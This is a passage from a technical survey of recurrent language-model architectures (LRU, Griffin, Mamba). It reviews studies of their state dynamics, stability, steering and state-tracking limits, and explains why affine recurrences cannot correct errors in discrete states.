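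Orvieto and colleagues' settings for movie reviews are a further reason for caution. Their best LRU for this task started with eigenvalue magnitudes between 0.5 and 0.9, which correspond to time constants of 1.4 to 9.5 bytes, or at most a word or two. Yet after training it classified whole reviews with 89.4 percent accuracy. Either training lengthened these time constants considerably, or other parts of the network combined evidence from across the review.

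### Reconstructing a chaotic system

The most direct study of what an LRU's state contains doesn't use text. In *Delay Embedding Theory of Neural Sequence Models*, Ostrow, Eisen and Fiete (2024) asked whether sequence models can recover a system's hidden variables from the history of one visible variable. Takens's theorem shows that this is possible in principle. For a suitable system, a list of enough past values of a single variable, called a delay embedding, traces out a smoothly deformed copy of the full system's motion.

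An LRU forms something similar without any training, whereas a transformer has to learn which past inputs to attend to. Each LRU unit holds a different weighted sum of past inputs, with weights that depend on its λ, so together the units summarize the recent past in many different ways.

Ostrow and colleagues trained one-layer LRUs and one-layer GPT-style transformers, with widths from 10 to 100, on the Lorenz system, a chaotic system with three variables. The networks learned to predict the next value of one variable from noisy observations. Ostrow and colleagues then tested how well a decoder could recover the two unobserved variables from the layer's output, and whether states close together in the Lorenz system were also close together in the network.

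The LRUs did better on these tests from the start, while the transformers began far behind and gradually approached them during training. The LRUs also predicted slightly more accurately. Networks with better embeddings tended to predict better, and the correlation was 0.76 when embeddings were judged by how well a small neural network could decode the hidden variables from them. However, noise increased the LRUs' error by a larger percentage than the transformers'. In one example network of each kind, the LRU's output had an effective dimension of 1.29, compared with 2.47 for the transformer and about 2 for the real system. Ostrow and colleagues suggest that the LRU folds the butterfly too tightly, so noise can more easily move a state from one part of the path to another.

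This analysis works on input that never settles, where a search for fixed points would have found only the single point given by the formula. The butterfly in the LRU's state comes from the input rather than from an attractor of the network itself, and it would disappear if the input became constant. The method also requires knowing the true system in order to compare the state with it. The Lorenz system is defined by three equations, but nobody has an equivalent for English text.

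### Hawk, Griffin and RecurrentGemma

De, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Griffin*, developed the LRU into a layer for large language models. Their Hawk model, with up to 7 billion parameters, uses only recurrent layers to carry information between tokens. Griffin, with up to 14 billion, has one layer of local attention for every two recurrent layers. The state is real-valued, because complex numbers did not help with language, and each unit's update is

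h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + √(1 − a_t²) (i_t x_t), with a_t = a^(8r_t)

Here a is a learned constant between 0 and 1, and the gates r_t and i_t depend on the current input but not on the state. The time constant for a given token is 1/(8r_t |ln a|), so halving r_t doubles it. At the start of training, the time constants range from about 9.5 to 1,000 tokens when r_t = 1, and from 95 to 10,000 when r_t = 0.1. A small r_t also makes √(1 − a_t²) small, so the token barely changes the unit's value.

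De and colleagues don't discuss fixed points, but the formula is again short. For a constant input, write a_x and i_x for the values of a_t and i_t that it produces. The unit's resting value is

h* = √((1 + a_x)/(1 − a_x)) i_x x

The argument about stacks also applies to Hawk, so a 7-billion-parameter model has one resting state for each token when that token is repeated forever. It extends to Griffin too, because the output of local attention depends continuously on a limited number of recent inputs (1,024 by default) and settles once those inputs settle.

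Research on trained models of this kind has instead relied on removing components. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (2025) does this with RecurrentGemma, which has Griffin's pattern of layers, at 2 and 9 billion parameters, and with Jamba, a larger hybrid. *Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026) cites earlier findings that removing attention from hybrids causes severe failures when the model must retrieve a specific item from the text. Its own experiments on the hybrid Qwen3.5 support this, and also show that removing the recurrent layers harms ordinary language modeling more than removing attention does.

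Two studies that intervene on the recurrent state reach different conclusions about retrieval. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) ran models on a text, then kept either the attention layers' record of it or the recurrent state and reset the other. It concludes that the recurrent state doesn't work as a memory from which the model can look up items. *The Key Handoff* (2026) replaced the state of the recurrent layers after the last attention layer, and found that in four hybrids these layers can retrieve a stored association on their own. Both could be right if attention does most of the retrieval and the last recurrent layers provide a second route. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) examines what the linear-attention layers contribute to a hybrid's retrieval circuit. None of the three papers uses fixed points to determine what each component does.

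A search found no fixed-point analysis of a trained Hawk, Griffin or RecurrentGemma, and no published measurements of their time constants on real text. These would be fairly easy to measure by multiplying the recorded values of a_t, as with the derivatives in the ParaRNN models. For the original LRU, the evidence comes from benchmark classifiers, small models of Wikipedia text and the one-layer networks trained on Lorenz data.

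## Pretrained Mamba models: stability, state geometry and steering

Like Griffin, Mamba lets each token change how quickly the recurrent state decays. Trained Mamba models with billions of parameters are freely available, so researchers can examine their states on real text. They often borrow terms from dynamical systems or control theory, but they rarely look for fixed points or the surfaces along which the state moves.

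### How a token sets the step size

A Mamba layer divides its input into channels and gives each channel several state variables. One variable follows the update

h_t = e^(−aΔ_t) h_{t-1} + Δ_t B_t x_t

Here a is a learned positive constant, and x_t is the channel's input. The layer computes the step size Δ_t and the write weight B_t from the current token. A large step size nearly resets the variable and writes the new input strongly, while a small one preserves the old value and mostly ignores the input (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026, *Beyond State Capacity*).

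With a = 1, a step size of 0.01 keeps 99 percent of the old value, a step size of 1 keeps 37 percent, and a step size of 5 keeps less than 1 percent. Over a stretch of text, the fraction that remains is e^(−a ΣΔ), where ΣΔ is the sum of the step sizes of its tokens. A single token with a large step size can therefore erase information kept through many earlier tokens, as can happen with an LSTM's forget gate.

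If one token repeated forever, each variable would settle at a fixed point with a short formula, as in the LRU. When aΔ is small, the fixed point is close to Bx/a, which does not contain Δ. The step size Δ then determines how fast the variable settles but hardly affects the value it settles at, so studying the fixed points alone would reveal little about the mechanism that distinguishes Mamba from earlier state-space models.

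### Five million state variables

The largest model in the original release is Hugging Face's *mamba-2.8b* (2023), with 2.8 billion parameters, 64 layers and a width of 2,560. EasyDeL, a software library, lists Mamba's default settings, which double the width to 5,120 channels and give each channel 16 state variables. The recurrent state therefore has

64 × 5,120 × 16 = 5,242,880 variables

This leaves out the few recent inputs that each layer keeps for a short convolution, which mixes the current token with the three before it. A Hugging Face configuration for the newer Mamba-2, with the same width and depth, has 128 state variables per channel, or about 42 million in total.

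The flip-flop network had 1,000 state variables. A full Jacobian for Mamba-2.8B would have about 27 trillion entries, but within a layer only the diagonal entries are nonzero, and the model already computes them. Mamba-2 is simpler still, because the variables in each of its 80 heads per layer share one decay factor. Its 42 million variables therefore have only 5,120 decay factors at any token. The eigenvalues are easy to obtain, but as with the LRU, they don't capture how one layer affects the next.

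### Why Mamba's recurrence cannot be chaotic

Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon (2024), in *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners*, wanted to know whether small rounding errors could grow out of control as Mamba reads a text. They calculated the largest Lyapunov exponent, which is the average rate at which two nearby states separate:

λ_max = lim (1/T) log ‖J_T ⋯ J_2 J_1‖ as T → ∞

J_t is the Jacobian at step t, and the double bars denote the largest factor by which a matrix stretches any vector. Small differences grow exponentially if the exponent is positive and shrink if it is negative.

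In Mamba, J_t is diagonal, and its entry for variable i is e^(−a_i Δ_{t,i}). Multiplying diagonal matrices multiplies their entries, so after T steps the entry is e^(−a_i ΣΔ_{t,i}), and the largest such entry is the stretch. Taking its logarithm and dividing by T gives the largest exponent, which is −a_i times the average step size for the slowest-fading variable. The software computes a_i as an exponential and the step size with the softplus function, ln(1 + eˢ), so both are positive and the largest exponent cannot exceed zero.

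If the slowest variable's average step size stays above zero, the exponent is negative. With a = 1 and an average step size of 0.01, a gap between two states shrinks to 0.005 percent of its original size after 1,000 tokens. If the average tends to zero, so does the exponent, and the gap may never close. An exponent of zero therefore does not guarantee convergence, although Halloran and colleagues write that trajectories with an exponent of zero or less end up at the same fixed point or cycle. On ordinary text, there is usually no fixed point or cycle to reach, because the input keeps changing.

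The proof treats a layer's inputs as given. In a stack, a disturbance in the first layer changes the inputs of the second, including its step sizes. If the derivatives between layers stay bounded, states in the stack still can't separate exponentially on a given text, because each layer's own factors are below 1. But the resulting bound for 64 layers can grow as the 63rd power of the text's length, so it allows a disturbance to grow enormously, though temporarily, in a document of ordinary size.

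The proof also doesn't cover generation, when the model's output becomes its next input. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) explains how such a loop can be chaotic in a transformer whose next input is an average of token embeddings weighted by its predictions.

We can infer almost nothing about what Mamba computes from its stability. The proof of stability uses only the signs of a and Δ, so it applies equally to an untrained model, a model trained on English and a model trained on computer code.

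Halloran and colleagues' experiments only loosely test the practical consequence of stability. They compared Mamba with Pythia, a family of transformers trained on the same data, and measured how much lower numerical precision changed accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. With one 16-bit format, accuracy changed by 0.10 percentage points for Mamba and 0.13 for Pythia. With another, it changed by 0.48 for Mamba and 0.41 for Pythia. After fine-tuning, Mamba's accuracy changed less than Pythia's in both formats (0.10 against 0.14, and 0.18 against 0.28). Comparing the hidden states token by token would have tested the theorem more directly, since total accuracy can stay the same while many individual answers change.

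### Changing the step sizes on ten tokens

Yarden and colleagues showed that the step sizes control whether Mamba remembers a particular item. They gave two Mamba-2 models, with 8 and 7.3 billion parameters, a name to look up, followed by a phonebook of names and numbers. The name came first, so the models could have ignored every other entry, but accuracy still fell as the phonebook grew. Writing the word "target" next to the right entry more than doubled the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on long phonebooks.

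Yarden and colleagues then reran the unmarked phonebook, replacing the step sizes on the roughly ten tokens of the correct phone number with those from the marked version. Accuracy rose almost to the level of the marked phonebook. The reverse swap lowered accuracy on the marked phonebook to the unmarked level. Multiplying the step sizes on the correct number by a large enough factor made accuracy nearly perfect, and shrinking them reduced accuracy to nearly zero.

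This is strong evidence because the update equation predicts the direction of each effect. However, the intervention requires knowing in advance which tokens matter. Large step sizes also erase earlier content, so the same change could hurt performance on a task that needs several items at once.

The cause of the wrong step sizes lies outside the recurrence. With the mark, linear classifiers could reliably tell from a token's representation whether it belonged to the right entry after one or two layers, but without it they needed nearly ten. The step sizes reflected this information only several layers after that, past many of the layers that matter most for storing the number. Studying each layer's recurrence could identify the bad step sizes, but explaining them requires following information from layer to layer.

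### Influence scores in three Mamba models

A token's step size affects how long its contribution lasts, and Mabrok and Zafari (2025), in *Controllability Analysis of State Space-Based Language Model*, tried to measure the total effect of that contribution. They drew on two ideas from control theory: controllability, which is how far inputs can steer a system's state, and observability, which is how far the outputs reveal that state. Their influence score for the token at position k adds up its effects on the layer's own output and all later outputs:

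I(k) = Σ_{j≥k} ‖C_j A_{j−1} ⋯ A_{k+1} B_k‖

B_k writes the token into the state, the A matrices carry it forward, and C_j reads it out at position j. (For the token's own output, the term is just C_k B_k.)

They computed the score for one model with 130 million parameters and two with 2.8 billion, one of which was trained on the filtered SlimPajama dataset. In six experiments, they varied the sampling temperature, type of prompt, type of word, layer, position and amount of noise in the text.

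| Measurement | Mamba-130M | Mamba-2.8B | Mamba-2.8B, SlimPajama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score, reasoning prompts | 127 | 214 | 292 |
| Mean score, factual prompts | 112 | 193 | 271 |
| Mean score, early layers | 19 | 43 | 73 |
| Mean score, late layers | 217 | 283 | 457 |

Mabrok and Zafari interpret the higher scores in larger models to mean that the input has more control, and propose that the score grows with the logarithm of the number of parameters. With only two model sizes, any increasing curve would fit. The score also increases greatly from early to late layers in all three models, but this could reflect larger read and write weights in the late layers rather than more important computation there.

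Other results partly follow from how the score is defined. Tokens in the prompt scored higher than generated tokens, but the score sums over later outputs, and earlier tokens have more of them. In the SlimPajama model, prompts with the critical information at the end scored 282 on average, compared with 254 when it came at the beginning. Mabrok and Zafari conclude that important instructions should go last, but they didn't test whether models follow instructions better when they are placed there.

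The abstract states that only the SlimPajama model ranks content words above function words such as "the", but the results section reports this ranking for all three models.

The score also leaves out much of what makes Mamba selective. Its derivatives treat the A, B and C matrices as fixed, although each token helps to set them. The published algorithm uses B_k before the layer multiplies it by the step size, so a token that the layer hardly writes into its state could still get a high score. Because the calculation adds absolute values, effects that would cancel in the model add up instead. Deleting high-scoring tokens and measuring the change in the output would show how much these problems matter, but none of the six experiments does this.

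### A bottleneck in layer 20

In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) looked for a layer that limits Mamba-130M's performance and then amplified activity there. A method that splits a model's parameters into sparsely used parts pointed to layer 20 of 24. Layer 20's entropy, which measures how widely importance is spread among those parts, was 1.19, compared with an average of 1.04 for the first 19 layers. Removing parts of layer 20 changed the model's predictions far more than removing parts of layers 19 or 21.

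To choose what to amplify, Sunku Mohan and colleagues summed layer 20's hidden states over each text, giving more weight to tokens with more influence on later ones. The study's 768 "activation subspaces" appear to be the individual coordinates of this vector. They classed 668 coordinates as "delta-sensitive" because they varied strongly across texts, although this variation alone does not show that a coordinate responds to the step size Δ. They then set each of the 668 to zero in turn. This lowered next-token accuracy by at least 2 percent for 435 coordinates, which they multiplied by 5. It had little effect for another 155, which they multiplied by 2.

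The steering therefore scales 590 of 768 coordinates, which is hard to reconcile with a narrow bottleneck. The connection to dynamics comes mainly from a finer analysis that attributed much of the problem to a bias in the step-size calculation, which sets how fast the layer forgets by default.

Sunku Mohan and colleagues also trained a new architecture, Stable-Mamba, from scratch. The table separates its results from those of steering an existing model.

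| Benchmark average | Size | Original | Steered | Stable-Mamba, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULER | 130M | 72.6% | 78.3% | 81.7% |
| RULER | 1.4B | 84.2% | 86.2% | 97.2% |
| RULER | 2.8B | 85.1% | 86.8% | 97.6% |
| Long Range Arena | 130M | 52.0% | 60.9% | 68.0% |
| Long Range Arena | 1.4B | 56.1% | 63.6% | 68.2% |
| Long Range Arena | 2.8B | 65.6% | 67.5% | 77.8% |

Steering helped the smallest model most. At 2.8 billion parameters, steering added less than 2 points on either benchmark, while the new architecture, Stable-Mamba, added about 12. That larger gain is weak evidence for the bottleneck because Stable-Mamba combines seven changes, including state updates at several timescales and sparse attention, and Sunku Mohan and colleagues did not test each one separately.

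Across seven models and six benchmarks, they report an average improvement of 8.27 percent from steering. For Mamba itself, they report the largest gain, 17.5 percent, on IFEval, a test of instruction following. However, in their comparison of steering targets, the chosen intervention, steering in layer 20, left IFEval accuracy unchanged at 72.5 percent, while steering other layers or randomly chosen coordinates lowered it.

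The long-context tests also used short inputs. The Long Range Arena sequences had 100 tokens, the RULER texts 1,000, and the LongBench v2 texts 256. Every original Mamba model already scored 100 percent accuracy on LongBench v2. These results can't show whether steering improves memory over many thousands of tokens.

### States that all point the same way

The sentiment networks had a simple geometry that matched what they computed. In *Lost in State Space*, Wagh and Singh (2026) found an even simpler geometry in Mamba-130M, but it seemed to contain almost no information. They fed the model 1,000 pairs of sentences and compared the final recurrent states. The mean cosine similarity was 0.9999, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction.

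They then trained a small classifier on these states to detect ungrammatical sentences in the CoLA dataset. In all three runs, it labeled all 1,043 validation sentences as grammatical, including the 322 that weren't, so its answers had zero correlation with the correct ones. Classifiers trained on the layer's outputs instead of its raw state reached a correlation of about 0.25.

A large component shared by all the states could produce the same similarity by masking the differences between sentences. Suppose each state is m + e, where m is the same for all sentences and e varies with the sentence. If the e vectors are about equally long and perpendicular to m and to each other, a cosine of 0.9999 means that e is about 1 percent as long as m. In two dimensions, the states (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9998, but subtracting their average, (100, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0,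 −1), which point in opposite directions.

Wagh and Singh's own numbers support this explanation. For "The cat sat on the mat" and "Quantum entanglement defies classical intuition", the third coordinates of the states were −0.0032 and −0.0033. These differ only in the fourth decimal place, but by about 3 percent. A classifier trained on the same kind of raw state also judged the sentiment of movie-review sentences with 79.0 percent accuracy, compared with 84.4 percent for the best Mamba method, though Wagh and Singh ran this test only once.

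High similarity also didn't prevent other representations from being useful, so direction alone can't explain the failure on CoLA. On a set of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings, the outputs Wagh and Singh took at the end of every 32 tokens had a mean cosine similarity of 0.9999, and the classifier trained on such outputs scored 0.246 on CoLA. One of their representations from RoBERTa, a transformer, had a mean cosine similarity of 0.9985, yet its similarities correlated with the human ratings at 0.532.

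Wagh and Singh suggest that slow forgetting and a shared write projection push every sentence's state in the same direction, but they didn't test this. They averaged each channel's 16 state variables into one before the analysis, which may have removed information. They also didn't try subtracting the average state before training the classifier. Yarden and colleagues used the full state of much larger Mamba-2 models and could recover which of 20 professions a phonebook-like list gave for a person.

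Low apparent dimension is therefore poor evidence that Mamba-130M has reduced a sentence to a few meaningful quantities, or that it has lost the sentence's content. Principal component analysis automatically removes a constant shared vector, but it could still mislead if the shared part grows with the length of the text, because the first component would then mostly measure length.

### Beliefs and counts in small Mamba models

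In small models trained on artificial sequences, researchers know what the state should contain. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) generated each sequence from a hidden Markov model in which an unseen variable jumps among five values and produces a visible symbol at every step. Every sequence used new probabilities, which the network received at the start. To predict well, the network had to keep updating its estimate of how likely each hidden value was.

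A Mamba with 3.77 million parameters did this accurately. The uncertainty of its predictions differed from the exact answer by an average of 0.024 bits, compared with 0.049 for a transformer and 0.411 for an LSTM. Its final-layer representations formed five clusters, one for each hidden value, and confidence varied within each cluster. Agarwal and colleagues interpret the clusters as the five corners of the simplex of possible beliefs.

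The clusters correspond to a hidden cause of the data, which makes them easier to interpret than the cosines in Mamba-130M. But they come from the output of the last layer, not the recurrent state, and Agarwal and colleagues didn't test whether the clusters attract nearby states or what moving a state from one cluster to another does. As with the simplexes in text classifiers, the arrangement could come more from the prediction task than from the recurrence.

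Bondaschi, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *From Markov to Laplace*, gave a fuller account of how Mamba updates its state. They trained a one-layer Mamba-2 on random Markov chains. In a chain of order k, the last k symbols determine the probabilities of the next one. Each sequence came from a new chain, so the model had to learn the probabilities while reading. With two symbols, the best estimate of the chance that the next symbol is 1 is

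(n₁ + 1) / (n + 2)

where n is how often the current k symbols have appeared before, and n₁ is how often a 1 followed them.

The model learned this rule, and Bondaschi and colleagues explained how it does so for chains of order 1. The short convolution combines the present symbol with the previous one, so the layer can recognize each transition and add a fixed vector to the state. The decay factor stays close to 1, so the state keeps a running count of every transition. The read weights C_t select the counts of transitions from the current symbol. The researchers constructed a simplified Mamba that does this exactly and found the same structure in trained weights. The full model failed without the convolution.

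The mechanism resembles the sentiment networks' line attractor, with a separate running total for each kind of transition. Bondaschi and colleagues then added a symbol that marked a change to a new chain. The trained model reduced the decay factor to zero at that symbol, which erased the old counts in a single step, and then returned it to 1. The eigenvalues therefore have a clear meaning here only when they are read together with the token that sets them.

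They also proved a lower bound on the memory this task requires. Suppose a recurrent model has d state variables, each stored with p bits, and its predicted probabilities must stay within ε of the best estimate. Then

d · p ≥ 2ᵏ (1 − 3ε) log(1/ε)

The bound applies to recurrent models of any depth. The model has to store separate information about each of the 2ᵏ possible contexts of k binary symbols. At 32 bits per variable, Mamba-2.8B's state holds about 168 million bits. If ε is 0.01, the bound exceeds that capacity at around k = 25.

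The state grows exponentially because the model must learn an unknown chain in which every context has its own independent probabilities. If the chain were fixed and training had already stored its probabilities in the weights, the state would need to hold only the last k symbols, or k bits. Many contexts in English share grammar and meaning, so the bound does not establish how much state a language model needs. A large state can also be easy to explain, since one rule can describe a million variables that all count contexts in the same way.

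### Fixed points across layers instead of tokens

Among these studies, Bondaschi and colleagues' account of the counting model comes closest to the earlier manifold analyses, because it identifies the directions that store information and predicts how each token moves the state along them. Agarwal and colleagues' clusters and Wagh and Singh's cosines describe geometry but not motion. The Lyapunov proof is dynamical analysis, but it addresses stability in general rather than any fixed point or manifold. The influence score multiplies actual state transitions but measures only sensitivity. The term "subspaces", as applied to layer 20, is mostly borrowed vocabulary.

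In *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics*, Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues (2026) looked for fixed points across layers, treating depth as time. They asked where each token's representation would end up if it passed through more and more layers. Because Mamba normalizes its representations, they modeled each one as a point on a sphere. Each layer moves that point according to a weighted combination of the token's representation and those of earlier tokens.

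They proved that nearly every starting arrangement converges exponentially to the first token's representation or its exact opposite. The theorem simplifies the model by assuming that all layers have the same parameters, all channels share the same step sizes and decay rate, and the matrix that combines the read and write weights is symmetric. Under these assumptions, the first token never moves, which makes it a natural point of attraction. Another theorem allows the parameters to change with depth.

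In their experiments on Falcon-Mamba-7B, a pretrained model with 7 billion parameters, the weight on the first token increased with depth and was dominant in the later layers. This agrees with the general tendency.

A working language model cannot reach the fixed point. If every token's representation converged to plus or minus the first token's, the last layer could distinguish at most two cases at each position, far too few to predict the next word. A trained model must therefore stop well short of the limit, or other parts of it, such as the convolutions that the equations omit, must counteract the attraction. In either case, its predictions depend on the remaining differences between tokens, which the fixed point does not describe.

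## State tracking: the attractors that affine recurrences cannot have

Some tasks require state tracking, which means holding one of several discrete states exactly and updating it with every token. Suppose three cups stand in the order ABC, and each token is an instruction to swap two positions. Swapping the first two cups and then the last two gives BCA, while the same swaps in the opposite order give CAB. There are only six possible orders, but a model that loses track once will usually be wrong from then on. Following variables through a computer program also requires state tracking.

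The flip-flop network stored its eight states as attractors, so a slightly disturbed state returned to the right corner. S4, the LRU, Mamba and the recurrent layers of Griffin all use an affine recurrence instead:

h_t = A(x_t) h_{t-1} + b(x_t)

For any given token, this update is a linear function of the state plus a constant. No such recurrence can both preserve a set of discrete states exactly and correct errors in them.

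### Which updates an affine recurrence can represent

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, proved that S4 and Mamba, with a fixed number of layers and realistic numerical precision, can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class solvable by circuits of fixed depth. The state is a sum of past inputs, each multiplied by a product of A matrices. If A is the same at every step, or always diagonal, a shallow circuit can compute these products in parallel. Composing permutations of five objects, a form of state tracking, is among the hardest problems in a larger class, NC¹. If the two classes differ, as most theorists believe, neither model can solve this problem for sequences of every length.

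Merrill and colleagues trained models to compose the 60 permutations of five objects that consist of an even number of swaps. An ordinary recurrent network with one layer learned to do this at every length tested, while transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences grew. These three also needed more layers for another set of 60 operations that fixed-depth circuits can handle, so the complexity argument doesn't explain all their difficulties.

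Adding a nonlinear function to the recurrence removes the theoretical limit, and so does letting each token select a full matrix A. A one-layer model with full matrices is still affine, but it learned the permutations as well as the recurrent network did.

Mamba has trouble with a much simpler task, parity, which means determining whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) proved that a linear recurrence with finite precision can solve parity at every length only if some A has an eigenvalue that is negative or not real. Parity requires the state to alternate during a run of 1s. Multiplying by −1 makes it alternate, while repeatedly multiplying by a positive number makes it converge or grow without alternating. Counting modulo 3 needs eigenvalues with an imaginary part, because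 repeated multiplication by a real number can't cycle through three values.

Mamba's decay factors lie between 0 and 1. Grazzi and colleagues replaced each factor s with 2s − 1, which lies between −1 and 1. They trained both versions on parity with sequences of up to 40 bits and tested them at lengths from 40 to 256. The original did no better than guessing, while the best of three runs with the modified version was always right. They made a similar change to DeltaNet, whose matrices have the form I − βkkᵀ. With β = 2 and k = (1, −1, 0)/√2, this matrix swaps the first two coordinates of the state, which represents swapping two cups. A model that multiplies enough such matrices in enough layers can represent any task that a finite-state machine can perform.

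Another approach uses complex numbers to let each token rotate the state without shrinking it. *Bridging Expressivity and Scalability with Adaptive Unitary SSMs* (Karuvally, Keller and colleagues, 2025) introduced a model of this kind, called AUSSM. Rotating the state by a sixth of a turn at each 1 in the input counts the 1s modulo 6. The paper proved that AUSSM layers combined with Mamba layers can represent a broad class of tasks that includes permutations of up to four objects. These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but don't establish that training finds them or that the resulting model tolerates small errors.

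### Why an affine recurrence cannot correct its state

Chung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, studied what happens to those errors. Take a sequence of tokens that leaves every arrangement as it was, such as the same swap performed twice. Applying an affine recurrence over the whole sequence gives a single affine map, F(h) = Ah + b. Let c_g be the hidden state that represents arrangement g. To track exactly, the network needs F(c_g) = c_g for every g. Subtracting this equation for two arrangements g and g′ gives

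A(c_g − c_g′) = F(c_g) − F(c_g′) = c_g − c_g′

So A leaves every difference between two representations unchanged, and likewise every combination of such differences. If δ is an error in one of these directions, then

F(c_g + δ) = c_g + Aδ = c_g + δ

The sequence leaves the size of the error unchanged. None of the c_g can be an attractor, because the network doesn't pull the state back along the directions that could turn one arrangement into another.

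Suppose a one-dimensional map F(h) = ah + b has to store two states, +1 for even and −1 for odd. Keeping both states in place requires a + b = 1 and −a + b = −1, so a = 1 and b = 0. If noise then moves the state from 1 to 1.2, it stays at 1.2. Choosing a = 0.9 would shrink the error, but it would also shrink the distance between the two states by the same factor.

A nonlinear map can avoid this. The function F(h) = tanh(2h)/tanh(2) also has fixed points at 1 and −1, but its slope there is about 0.15. Starting from 1.2, the distance to 1 falls from 0.2 to 0.02 after one application and to 0.003 after two. The slope at 0 is about 2.1, so 0 is an unstable fixed point that separates the two basins, as the saddles did in the flip-flop network.

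This advantage exists only for discrete states. On a line attractor, such as the one in the sentiment LSTM, every point is a valid stored value, so even a nonlinear network can't correct an error along the line.

A stack of affine layers with nonlinear maps between them is not affine as a whole, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. But if the state of every layer returns exactly, the same reasoning works one layer at a time. Suppose two arrangements have different hidden states, and consider the lowest layer where they differ. The layers below it have the same states in both cases, so this layer receives the same inputs and applies the same affine map. It must therefore preserve the difference between the two states, along with any error in that direction.

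The argument assumes a fixed text. A model that writes the current order of the cups into its output and reads it back can remove small errors, just as the single linear unit gained two attractors by reading its own output. If the text restates the order, an affine model can also recover by setting A to zero at that token and writing the correct state through b.

### How small errors add up

Trained networks are never exact. Chung and colleagues write the trained map as an exact one plus a small error η_j on the jth repetition of a state-preserving sequence, measured in the directions that separate the states. Since the exact part doesn't shrink earlier errors, the total after t repetitions is

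e(t) = e(0) + η_0 + η_1 + … + η_{t−1}

For example, in a hypothetical parity network, each 1 flips the sign of the state, and each 0 should leave the state unchanged but instead adds 0.005. On training sequences of up to 60 bits, the state drifts by at most 0.3, so its sign is always right. But if a longer sequence has a single 1 followed only by 0s, the state starts at −1 and reaches zero after 200 0s, and the answer is wrong after that.

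On random bits, the same network would do much better. Every sign flip reverses the errors accumulated so far, so they mostly cancel, and the typical drift after 1,000 bits is only about 0.16. A network that never corrects its errors can therefore score well on a parity test that uses random sequences.

### Tests on sequences of up to 1,000 tokens

Chung and colleagues trained eleven kinds of affine network and two whose update depends nonlinearly on the state: an ordinary tanh network and one with a gate computed from both the token and the state. The tasks were parity, addition modulo 6 and permutations of three objects. Training sequences grew from two tokens to 60. The team then tested each network on random sequences of 100 to 1,000 tokens and recorded the greatest length at which accuracy was still at least 90 percent.

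For each combination, the table gives the best result from 81 training runs, first with one layer and then with two. "Failed" means the network did not learn sequences of up to 60 tokens, and 60 means it learned them but fell below 90 percent at every longer length.

| Network | Parity | Addition modulo 6 | Permutations of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | Failed / 60 | Failed / 60 | Failed / failed |
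| Mamba with negative factors | 1,000 / 1,000 | 100 / 200 | 100 / 200 |
| Mamba-3, with complex factors | 200 / 300 | 100 / 100 | Failed / 60 |
| AUSSM | 1,000 / failed | 200 / 100 | Failed / failed |
| Gated DeltaProduct | 1,000 / 1,000 | 400 / 200 | 400 / 200 |
| Token-gated network | 1,000 / 700 | 300 / 400 | 500 / 1,000 |
| tanh network | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| State-gated network | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |

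The tanh and state-gated networks passed at 1,000 tokens in every setting with all three random seeds. The affine networks did so in 13 of 66 settings, 12 of them on parity. Chung and colleagues attribute the parity results to the task's wide margin for error, since an error that keeps changing sign is harmless while it stays below half the distance between the two states.

The other exception was the two-layer token-gated network on permutations. Its gate depends on the token but not on the state, so each layer's recurrence is affine. With the same settings, the three seeds averaged only 467 tokens, with a standard deviation of 462. Training can evidently find a solution whose errors stay small for 1,000 tokens, but it doesn't do so reliably.

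The original Mamba can't represent parity at every length, so its failure in the table isn't evidence about error correction. Gated DeltaProduct is a better test because it applies two DeltaNet-style matrices at each token, which lets it come arbitrarily close to any permutation of three objects. Its best run still did not pass beyond 400 tokens.

To examine correction more directly, Chung and colleagues added a little noise to the hidden state at token 20 and compared the disturbed run with an undisturbed one on the same input. In the one-layer tanh network for permutations, only about five millionths of the disturbance was left at token 1,000. In the token-gated network, the disturbance had grown by a factor of about 4 × 10¹¹ by token 500, but the distances between the network's six states had also grown enormously, and it still passed at that length. Mamba shrank the disturbance along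 with everything else in its state. The size of an error is therefore hard to interpret without comparing it with the distance between states.

A further experiment varied the nonlinear function in a one-layer network. Networks with tanh, ReLU and several functions that select or sort entries passed at 1,000 tokens. Networks that only rescaled the whole state vector, for example by fixing its length, failed to learn the task, although rescaling is nonlinear too. Chung and colleagues suggest, as an intuition rather than a proof, that rescaling treats nearly all directions alike and so can't shrink only the errors that matter.

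### Spread, separation and the point of failure

To compare errors with distances, Chung and colleagues grouped the hidden states at each step by the true arrangement and found the center of each group. They measured two quantities in the readout, where the network makes its decision. The spread R(t) is the average distance between a state and the center of its own group, and the separation M(t) is the smallest distance between any two centers. Their ratio is

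q(t) = R(t) / M(t)

If q is below one half, a state at the average distance from its own center is closer to that center than to any other. With M = 4 and R = 1, q is 0.25 and a typical state is easy to classify, but at R = 3 the groups overlap.

If the separation stays constant and the errors have a steady average η, q reaches one half at about

T = M / (2‖Wη‖)

where W is the readout matrix. In the hypothetical parity network, M = 2 and the drift is 0.005 per zero, which gives 200 tokens, as before.

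For permutations of three objects, q stayed below one half throughout in the one-layer tanh and state-gated networks. It was above one half from the start in Mamba and Mamba-3, and it started below one half and rose in the token-gated network and Mamba with negative factors. In these last two networks, most of the spread was at first in directions that don't distinguish the arrangements. Near the length at which each network failed, most of it was in the directions that do distinguish them, which are the ones the theorem concerns.

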